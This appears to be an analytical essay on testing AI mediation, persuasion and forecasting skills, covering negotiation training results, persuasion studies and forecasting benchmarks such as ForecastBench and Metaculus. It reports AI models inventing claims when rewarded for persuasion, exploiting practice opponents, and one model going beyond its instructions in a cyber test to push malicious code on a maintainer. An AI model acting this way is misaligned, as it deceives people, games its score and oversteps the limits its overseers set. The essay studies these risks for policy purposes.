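Suppose the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30. A price of $35 earns the buyer 15/20, or 0.75, and a price of $45 earns it 0.25. If the talks end without a deal, the buyer gets 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget, it loses a full point and the talks end. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal gives the buyer a negative score, so its best option is to walk away.

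During training, the buyer negotiates many times and the program compares its attempts. Suppose four attempts at the $50 negotiation score 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The program makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the best attempt and less likely to write what it wrote in the two failures. The attempt that scored the average has little effect. Nobody has to tell the buyer which tactics are good, and a program can repeat the process on hundreds of products without a human judge.

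The buyer soon learned that low opening offers led to better prices, and then made them so low that sellers kept walking away. After about 20 rounds of training, it raised its offers a little and began to reach agreements again. Later it lowered them once more, but by then it was persuasive enough to keep about 90% of the talks on course for a deal. Its average score on products it had not seen in training rose from 0.01 to 0.77. The best model without this training in the comparison, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, scored 0.40.

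This is strong evidence that a scored test can produce rapid improvement, but a mediator would need to improve at a different skill. A deal at any price between $30 and $50 creates the same total gain of $20, and the formula rewards the buyer only for taking a larger share of it. GPT-5.4 and the trained buyer each closed about 92% of deals. The trained buyer came out ahead because it captured about 84% of the available gain in the deals it made, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4.

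Against a tougher seller, GPT-5.4, the model that reached fewer agreements scored higher. The trained buyer closed 75% of deals and scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% and scored 0.18. A shopper might reasonably choose the trained buyer, but a government that chose its negotiator by this score would get better terms only when talks succeeded. Talks that could have benefited both sides would fail much more often, which could be disastrous in ceasefire negotiations.

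Bargaining over several issues leaves more room for both sides to gain, because each can give way on what matters less to it. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms, and rewarded them for the seller's own benefit. With the standard training settings, the two larger sellers did clearly better than before, but the buyers' losses came to about 90% of the sellers' gains, and the combined benefit did not detectably rise. With training adjustments three times as large, the buyers' losses fell to around half of the sellers' gains, and the combined benefit rose. Training on a selfish score can therefore increase the combined benefit, but here that depended on a technical setting unrelated to fairness.

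They also found training can teach a model to exploit its practice opponents. One small seller, trained with adjustments ten times the standard size, improved mostly against a buyer from the same family of models as its practice partners. In failed talks, it kept making counter-offers without conceding anything. A tester who used only that family of buyers would have overestimated its skill.

A score that ignores honesty can do more damage. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models play the prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for making another model, the juror, more confident of guilt. The smaller of their two main models raised a sceptical juror's confidence from 10% to about 59% before training and to about 96% afterwards. The model's made-up claims rose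 from about one per trial to more than six. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's confidence, but the reward did not favour them over invention. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports a similar result for price negotiation, where selecting agents for the best payoff favoured psychological pressure and mild deception.

Better scoring can reduce these problems. Wei, Desai and colleagues got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by giving the model a few honest examples to start from, telling it which tactics were acceptable, and penalising bad ones in its reward. For mediation, a tester could also measure the benefit to each side and multiply the two. A deal worth 0.9 to one party and 0.1 to the other would then score 0.09, while a deal worth 0.5 to each would score 0.25. Adding the benefits would give both deals the same score.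 Multiplying them is close to a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950, although it cannot show whether anyone lied or whether the deal will last.

When no formula captures what matters, developers can use another AI model as the judge. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mediator this way in *ProMediConv*, using simulated disputes based on 972 real cases. They warn that a successful outcome can hide how the mediation changed the people involved, so their benchmark also tracks each party's attitude throughout. A mediator trained on a judge's score may still learn to produce whatever scores well, and the judge could give high scores to polite dialogue that doesn't produce a settlement people would accept.

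Training a model on a test also conflicts with using that test to measure progress, because measuring progress requires questions that are new to the model. A tester could publish a large set of practice disputes and keep a smaller set private. An official institute could hold the private set, but so could a university or a nonprofit. Forecasting tests largely avoid the conflict, because developers can train on past events and testers can ask about future ones.

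For the target argument, a good public benchmark would usually be enough. BlueDot suggests that its readers build tests and sell them to AI companies as training environments, and estimates that two people could produce a first batch in about a month. But a government can add pressure. Whittlestone and Clark propose official rankings of AI systems, perhaps modelled on Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. Companies already enter ForecastBench without official encouragement, but a developer would have a stronger reason to care about mediation if a ministry used mediation scores to choose a supplier.

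### What beneficial tests would measure

BlueDot's proposal begins with model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a new model can do. It estimates that about half of the evaluations in them measure general skills such as coding and writing, and about half concern dangers. This is BlueDot's impression of major releases, and it gives no count to support it. Listwan (2025), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, written for a BlueDot course, says that most AI benchmarks measure commercially valuable skills such as mathematics and programming. They could both be right, since developers may give hazards more space in their model cards than researchers do in benchmarks generally. Mediation doesn't clearly fit either half of BlueDot's estimate, because it isn't a standard hazard and has less commercial appeal than coding.

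BlueDot wants model cards to cover skills that could make the world safer. Its examples are safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and helping people find accurate information. Mediation is not among them, and only the last is close to a coordination skill. Citing the proposal in support of mediation tests therefore extends it, though the extension is a natural one.

Its advice on designing tests does carry over. BlueDot suggests asking safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks logging every time AI frustrates them or fails, then turning the common failures into test tasks. Mediators could keep similar logs, and might report that a model summarises each side's position well but fails to detect when someone is agreeing only to end the meeting. BlueDot also warns against general tests labelled as safety tests. Similarly, a mediation test that mostly rewarded clear writing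 would encourage developers to improve something they already work on.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, is interested in a wider range of abilities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early statement of the field's aims, argues that machines will need to be able to cooperate and to help others cooperate. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation asks researchers to define these abilities, find out how they arise and measure them in the most advanced models. It strongly prefers up-to-date methods of evaluating capabilities, and refers applicants to work on dangerous capabilities for examples. Much of what official testers have learned from testing for hazards would therefore be useful in testing for cooperation skills.

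The foundation separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and an institute would need to test the two differently. Testers should give a model good tools and every chance to succeed when checking whether it can devise a fair settlement, but leave it as an ordinary user would find it when checking whether it normally proposes one. A model might be able to devise a fair settlement and still tend to favour whichever party wrote the instructions.

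The foundation's call for more tests is also cautious, because many of these abilities are dual use. *Cooperative AI*, an introduction for newcomers to the field, notes that deception and extortion require the same abilities. The foundation is therefore particularly interested in measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses, and in whether developers can advance the beneficial abilities without the harmful ones. It is looking for researchers to do this work and does not say that a government must run the tests. Until researchers find such measures, a government that tested negotiation skill could not be sure whether it was encouraging beneficial or harmful abilities.

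Tests of bias are further along. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes an open benchmark for "epistemic virtues", such as giving well-judged probabilities and not flattering the user. In one method, a "flip test", the tester swaps the organisations or ideologies in a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. A "pedantic mode" would penalise statements that a careful reader could take in a false sense. Forethought would publish the results in a form journalists could use, and would sometimes change the methods so that developers could not tune their models to one version.

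Flip tests would suit mediation well. A tester could give a model a border dispute, swap the names of the two countries and see whether the proposed border moved. But if a government ran this test on a dispute in which it had a stake, the other side would have little reason to believe the result. A public benchmark that both countries could inspect and run themselves would be more convincing.

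## The case for putting hazards first

Official testers have limited staff and computing time, so a government can accept that tests of coordination skills would be useful and still decide to spend its money on hazards. At AISI, the people who now study manipulation would probably have to handle a mediation test as well, which would leave them less time to study manipulation.

### What a test result can change

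When AISI picks a subject, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI especially worsens. It also looks for work that a government-backed research body is best placed to do. Cyber attack fits all of these criteria. An AI system that mediates badly between neighbours does much less damage, and a university could test it just as well as a government.

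These criteria cover only the harm that AI could cause, not the harm it could prevent. A war that a better mediator could have averted may be as bad as anything on AISI's list. But the British government set up AISI to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and measuring how much good AI can do would be a different job. The criteria explain why AISI does not test mediation, but they leave open whether another public body should.

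Hazard tests also have people waiting for the results, because safety frameworks commit developers to act when a model crosses a threshold. No minister or company has made a similar promise about a mediation score. This matters because a test is only worth its cost if someone might act differently after seeing the result:

value of a test = (chance that it changes a decision × average loss avoided when it does) − cost

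The loss avoided has to be a net figure, since a false alarm can hold back a harmless model.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cyber test costs £2 million and has a 5% chance of leading a developer to restrict a dangerous model, and that the restriction would avoid an average loss of £1 billion. The expected benefit is £50 million, or £48 million after subtracting the test's cost. A mediation test costs £1 million and has a 1% chance of changing anyone's decision. If a changed decision avoids £20 million in legal costs and broken agreements, the expected benefit is £200,000, which is £800,000 less than the test costs. The table adds three variations.

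| Invented test | Chance that it changes a decision | Average loss avoided | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyber test | 5% | £1 billion | £2 million | £48 million |
| Mediation test that nobody has agreed to act on | 1% | £20 million | £1 million | −£0.8 million |
| Mediation test that a justice ministry has agreed to act on | 25% | £20 million | £1 million | £4 million |
| Extra cyber test added to a large collection | 0.3% | £1 billion | £2 million | £1 million |
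| Test of a tool for monitoring a major treaty | 1% | £10 billion | £1 million | £99 million |

If a ministry agrees to act on the mediation score, the test becomes worth running, but it still ranks far below the first cyber test. Even if the score were certain to change a decision, the test would be worth only £19 million. Reversing the ranking also requires higher stakes. With a 1% chance of changing a decision, a £1 million coordination test ranks above the first cyber test once the loss avoided exceeds £4.9 billion. Small claims would never add up to that much, but a war could easily cost more.

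The ranking can also reverse without such high stakes, because governments usually decide where to spend the next million pounds. AISI already has dozens of cyber tests and might learn little from one more. In the example, the extra cyber test is worth less than the mediation test that a ministry has agreed to act on. But if the new cyber test replaces one that has become too easy, it could be almost as valuable as the first cyber test.

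### Who would run the tests anyway

A developer that releases a dangerous model does not bear most of the harm. In the invented example, the cyber test costs £2 million and avoids an expected loss of £50 million, so society as a whole gains £48 million. If the developer would bear only 2% of that loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test saves it just £1 million, and a company that considered only its own interests would skip it. Companies have more reason to test useful skills, because buyers want to know whether a product works before they pay for it. Some firms already sell AI forecasts, for example, and have good reason to prove that their forecasts are accurate.

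Developers test for hazards, partly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators, but the tests vary in quality. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed uplift studies of harmful tasks. They found that the studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods. They recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Without testing the model alone, testers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

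Small samples are especially worrying in hazard testing, where missing a real danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If access to a model raised the share of people who can complete a harmful task fivefold, from 4% to 20%, a trial with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to detect an increase of that size at least 95% of the time.

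They also point out that researchers who study how people work with AI have mostly looked at harmless tasks, such as writing and medical decisions, rather than malicious ones. That field has the opposite imbalance, which an official programme focused on hazards partly offsets.

But peace has fewer paying customers than writing or medicine. It is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay. If two countries avoid a war, their neighbours keep their trade routes and receive fewer refugees, but the company whose software helped with the talks can't charge them for it. The company may therefore spend too little proving its software works, for much the same reason that a developer spends too little on testing for hazards.

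Forethought expects businesses to adopt AI for negotiation and arbitration to save money, and diplomats to adopt it more slowly. It thinks public or charitable money is particularly needed for confidential monitoring of agreements, which may require a large early investment and would have widely shared benefits. The case for leaving this work to the market is therefore much weaker for ceasefires and treaties than for supply contracts.

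Efforts to speed up a useful application can fail even where the market is weak. According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the work may become so cheap to automate that an early start hardly matters, or a new generation of AI may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought suggests choosing work that will be slow to automate because it needs human input. A mediation test with real disputants is one example, though involving people also makes it expensive.

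### Persuasion, a related skill tested as a hazard

Mediators and manipulators both have to work out what people want and find words that will change their minds. AISI has studied this overlap in a game in which one player questions another by text and tries to guess their gender, while the second player either lies or tells the truth. A model can take either role. AISI uses the game to measure how well models read people's intentions and manipulate them, but reading intentions is also a large part of mediation.

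Its biggest experiments are on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation.

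A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. When it was told to focus on facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had the first model write at least 12 versions of each reply, from which the second chose the best. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

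The gains in persuasion tended to come with a loss of accuracy. A model with web access checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. The model would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

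The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding weaker material.

In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking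 with the AI raised it by about 21p.

Speed explains much of the models' advantage. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

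In the follow-up, people could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. In a mediation test, both parties could therefore give excellent ratings to a mediator who had misled them. Testers would have to check the mediator's statements independently, as the persuasion researchers did.

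Persuasion has also caused trouble outside planned experiments. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which a model went beyond its instructions during a cyber test and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anyone who wants to put hazards first can reasonably ask why a government should encourage developers to make models better at getting people to agree.

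But persuasion and mediation overlap only partly. The models in these experiments persuaded people mainly by making many claims in a short time, which would be an odd way to mediate. In the *Science* study, models told to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. A mediation test that rewarded listening might therefore do little to improve the kind of persuasion that worries AISI.

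Safeguards can also partly separate good uses from bad ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Models could change average belief substantially in both directions. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory, and one recent OpenAI model almost always refused to promote it. But the *Science* study shows the limits of such safeguards, because anyone can download a small model, remove the restrictions and train it to persuade.

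The danger may also be smaller than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, yet there is no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. One likely reason is that the participants were paid to take part in a survey and held long conversations, whereas most voters would not talk at length with a campaign's chatbot. A mediator has less of this problem because the people in a dispute have already agreed to talk.

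Dual use is a stronger argument against promoting a skill than against measuring it. AISI tests persuasion because it could be dangerous. If mediation is dangerous for similar reasons, an institute that tests for hazards has reason to test it too, and could keep its test questions private. A biased mediator would be a particular concern because, if many governments and courts used systems built on the same model, its developer could influence all their negotiations by making it slightly favour one side.

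### When the wrong people reach agreement

Forethought, which wants more work on coordination tools, gives some of the clearest warnings about them. Tools that help people make and keep agreements could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and a small group plan a coup. AI companies could use them to collude against everyone else. Forethought also worries that automated enforcement could make people more selfish if they come to rely on it instead of the social ties that now encourage them to behave well.

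Forethought wants to speed up only carefully chosen coordination technology projects, those more likely to protect people than to help someone exploit them. It calls such tools "defence-favoured", but admits that it isn't yet sure which projects qualify. Confidentiality makes the choice harder, because the secrecy that lets two countries check compliance with a treaty would also help a cartel.

A mediation test could reward collusion. Suppose the only two bakeries in a town each sell 1,000 loaves a week at £2. An AI mediator helps them agree to charge £2.50, and their customers keep buying the same number. Each bakery gains £500 a week and the customers lose £1,000. A test that measured only the two parties' outcomes would give this agreement a high score, since both gained equally and neither wants to break it. A better test would count losses to outsiders and include some cases where the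 right response is to refuse to help.

Forethought answers its own warnings by arguing that the benefits are very large and that other people will probably build the tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. It adds that some uses, such as helping a group hold an open discussion, have little potential for abuse. Large benefits are a weak reply when the possible harms include a coup. The argument that others will build the tools anyway is more persuasive, but it also weakens the case for an official test meant to make them arrive sooner. It better supports a test that affects which version people build, for example by giving a lower score to a mediator that helps to fix prices.

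If only rich companies and powerful states can afford the best negotiation systems, they will get better terms from everyone else. The follow-up study raises the same concern about persuasion, but also notes that cheap systems could help small charities compete with richer rivals. An official test can't make systems cheaper, but it could show how well the inexpensive ones perform, which a weaker party to a negotiation would want to know.

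### Whether coordination tools speed up AI in general

Some people object to work on any AI application, however useful, because it may speed up the arrival of much more powerful AI and leave less time to prepare. For instance, a popular negotiation tool could attract investment to the whole industry. If that left less time to make AI safe, the tool might do more harm than good even if nobody misused it.

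Forethought replies that negotiation tools contribute little to core AI development. They might attract some investment, but they would also draw some talented people away from building more powerful models, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. For a well-chosen tool, the direct benefits and harms would almost certainly matter more.

Forethought accepts that other applications, such as tools that automate research, could speed up AI noticeably. For those, it would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later. It also thinks slowing down risky applications has a place, but finds this less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective ones. Attempts to slow down a technology turn people who want it into opponents.

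The reply is convincing for mediation but less so for strategic judgment. A model that planned well over long periods and anticipated rivals' decisions would help a foreign ministry, but it would also help an AI company choose its research and stay ahead of competitors. A test that helped developers improve this skill could therefore speed up AI development as a whole.

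## How forecasting skill is measured without an official tester

Forecasting is the coordination skill that private organisations measure best, so it shows how far testing can go without government involvement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have compared AI systems with leading human forecasters since 2024. In 2026 each found that the best AI systems had roughly caught up. Critics dispute what the results mean, partly because some of the human scores are old and partly because an AI system can copy other people's forecasts.

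### How ForecastBench works

FRI runs ForecastBench, which sets 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two kinds of question in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). A program writes 250 "dataset" questions by filling in templates with public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other 250 are "market" questions from four forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

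FRI fixes the questions ten days before forecasts are due. For each market question, it also records the market price, which is the probability the platform's users give the event at that time. Entrants on the main leaderboard see this price and submit their own probabilities, and FRI updates the scores each night as questions resolve. A new system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because FRI found it needed about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and became eligible on 20 October.

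Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, and some batches are easier than others. FRI therefore adjusts each Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, for the difficulty of the question. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market forecast. If an event happens after the market forecast was 70% and an entrant's was 80%, the entrant scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, which is better than the market because lower scores are better. If the market forecast had been 95% and the entrant's 93%, the entrant's raw score would look excellent at 0.005, but its adjusted score would be slightly worse than the market's. For dataset questions, FRI estimates the difficulty statistically. The two kinds of question count equally in the overall score.

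The human standard comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions once. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses their median forecast on each question. A median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. A reader of FRI's October post objected that it was unfair to compare one model with a crowd. This objection is weaker now because some of the leading AI entries also combine forecasts from several models.

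### How the gap closed

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. A coin flip scores 0.25 and perfect foresight scores 0, so the superforecasters were 68% of the way from a coin flip to perfect foresight, and GPT-4.5 was 60% of the way. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that trend and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

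FRI also opened the benchmark that month to outside systems, which could use any tools. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic were among the entrants, and that outside entries soon held second and third place behind the superforecasters.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander declared the race between AI and human forecasters over in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May and that Cassi's system has since become the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

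Several systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. FRI calculated the probability that a system just as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least as far behind by luck alone. This probability was 41% for Cassi, 15% and 16% for xAI's entries, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually conclude that a difference is real only if this figure is below 5%. FRI considered the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

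Parity came about four months before FRI's central estimate, but the comparison isn't exact. The estimate was for models with simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system, by contrast, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. The score therefore reflects this elicitation as well as the models' own skill.

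Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores from the autumn on the 100-point scale that FRI now uses, where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general models without special tuning just over 61. A forecaster would get 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not, so even the best are far from perfect.

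In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Harford's figures show a gap of nearly eight points, so this estimate seems optimistic unless much of the gap comes from search and other tools that general models can easily use.

FRI planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would test parity more directly. According to Harford, FRI was still gathering them in October. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

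### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus collects new human forecasts each time it tests forecasting bots. Its *FutureEval* describes a series of tournaments for the bots, with $175,000 a year in prizes. Metaculus compares the bots with ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their record on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions from January to April 2026, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

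The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the Pros gave to it. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 70% and the event happened, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it did not happen, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the Pros did better.

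| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) |

A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the average difference was equivalent to about a quarter of one per cent. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Weaker bots lowered the score of a larger team of all 274 bots to −12.08.

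Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. This means that if the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. A test with too few questions can easily give a high p-value even when one side is better. Metaculus warned against calling the spring result a tie.

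If the summer tournament had about as many shared questions as the spring one, its p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of about −6.6 to 6.1 points for the gap between the Pros and the bots, so either group could still be modestly better. To show that the two are equal for practical purposes, testers would have to decide in advance how large a gap they could ignore, then find that the whole interval lay within that limit. If they chose five points either way, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer average is closer to zero. Four times as many questions would roughly halve the interval's width.

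Both tests are live, which makes them more reliable than many other reports of AI matching people. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that most such claims relied on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced the claimed results. A backtest can give misleading results if any information about the outcome reaches the model.

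Open competitions provide weaker evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but he compares these results to exhibition matches. Luck affects who comes first when there are many entrants, and the best human forecasters may not have entered.

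### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, disputes FRI's conclusion. It would lose business if customers believed a much cheaper AI system was just as good. But its main criticisms are about the test's design, which anyone can check, and FRI acknowledges some of them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, objects most strongly to the age of the human baseline. AI systems keep improving and answering new questions, while the superforecasters' score comes from a single round in 2024. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so FRI had to compare them indirectly, through other models. FRI agrees that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

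The error could favour either side. Superforecasters today might do better than the 2024 group, particularly since top forecasters now use AI to find information. But FRI measures success on market questions against the market, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, an AI system has to forecast better than the superforecasters did to earn the same score. A new human round would largely settle this, so its results matter more than another small change on the leaderboard.

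Good Judgment also argues that FRI did not test superforecasters at their best, because they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* puts the average at around eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 on its most basic contracts, where they also revise their forecasts as news arrives. FutureEval partly addresses this complaint, because its Pros make new forecasts each season and can talk to one another. Even so, the Pros nearly lost their lead over the bots. But they had only three days for each question, so the tournament does not test how well people or bots track a crisis over months.

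Early results can also mislead. FRI's preliminary leaderboard scores new systems only on dataset questions, where AI has an advantage because it can quickly look up large amounts of data. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April only one still did. By July, 17 entries ranked above them, but FRI did not treat those rankings as final either.

Good Judgment's evidence that people remain ahead is weaker than its criticism of the benchmark. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market at forecasting US interest rate decisions, and says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a 100% chance of a cut while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but if the market was at 92%, the difference in Brier score was only 0.0064. If the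 100% forecast had been wrong, it would have scored 1, the worst possible. Superforecasters have also outperformed AI in Good Judgment's client work, according to the company, but it concedes that the sample is small.

Companies that sell AI forecasting also have a commercial interest in the results. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* uses ForecastBench results to promote the company's model. A buyer choosing between human forecasters and software therefore has good reason to look for a tester that sells neither.

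### Copying the market price

A system can do well on market questions without any forecasting skill if it repeats the price it is shown. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly in 26 of 122 cases. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the newer systems did the same.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), written under a pseudonym in August, examined whether any of 527 entries had forecast better than the market. It found that 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after the analysis accounted for the number of entries, since some would appear to beat the market by luck. The standard was slightly harsh because FRI scores entrants against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price they see.

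Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, came close to passing. Dominus argues that testing them without the allowance for luck is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis began. On that basis, both beat the market. Cassi's average squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so they could have copied them too. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

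Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. FRI gives its own test models the same market questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely more than the 50 points for always answering 50%. Submitting the price itself would have earned 70.9. Most of the models' gain over 50 points therefore came from the price, and their forecasts were, on average, slightly worse than the price alone.

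Dominus does not claim that systems with similar forecasts must have copied. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would answer those similarly. Developers of outside systems do not have to disclose what information they used. The only way to find out how much such a system depends on the market price is to run it without that price, and FRI has done that only with its own models.

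Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading general models added almost nothing to the information already in market prices, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, but that figure comes from a single round in which only 57 market questions had resolved by August, so it could be well off.

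A system that copies market prices is of little use to a government, because officials can already read those prices for free. AI would help them most on questions that have no market, and the score of 51.5 on such questions is a reason for caution. That score is for models without search tools, however, and specialised systems may do much better. FutureEval is less open to copying because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts, although a bot can still search for a market on a similar question.

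### Why companies entered

xAI and Google DeepMind entered ForecastBench without any government asking them to, as did smaller companies such as Cassi, Mantic and Torchcast. For forecasting at least, a nonprofit's leaderboard was enough to get major developers to submit systems for an independent test, and a good rank gave smaller companies something to advertise.

Entering does not prove that the benchmark made anyone work harder on forecasting. Once a team has a system, it takes little work to download the questions and upload answers. The team can also enter anonymously, so a poor result need not embarrass it. Models were also improving before outsiders could compete. The adjusted score fell from 0.131 for GPT-4 to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, probably in large part because models became better at reasoning in general.

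Forecasting companies also have customers to satisfy. Alexander points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and can take weeks, so a company with a fast and accurate AI forecaster could sell it even without a leaderboard.

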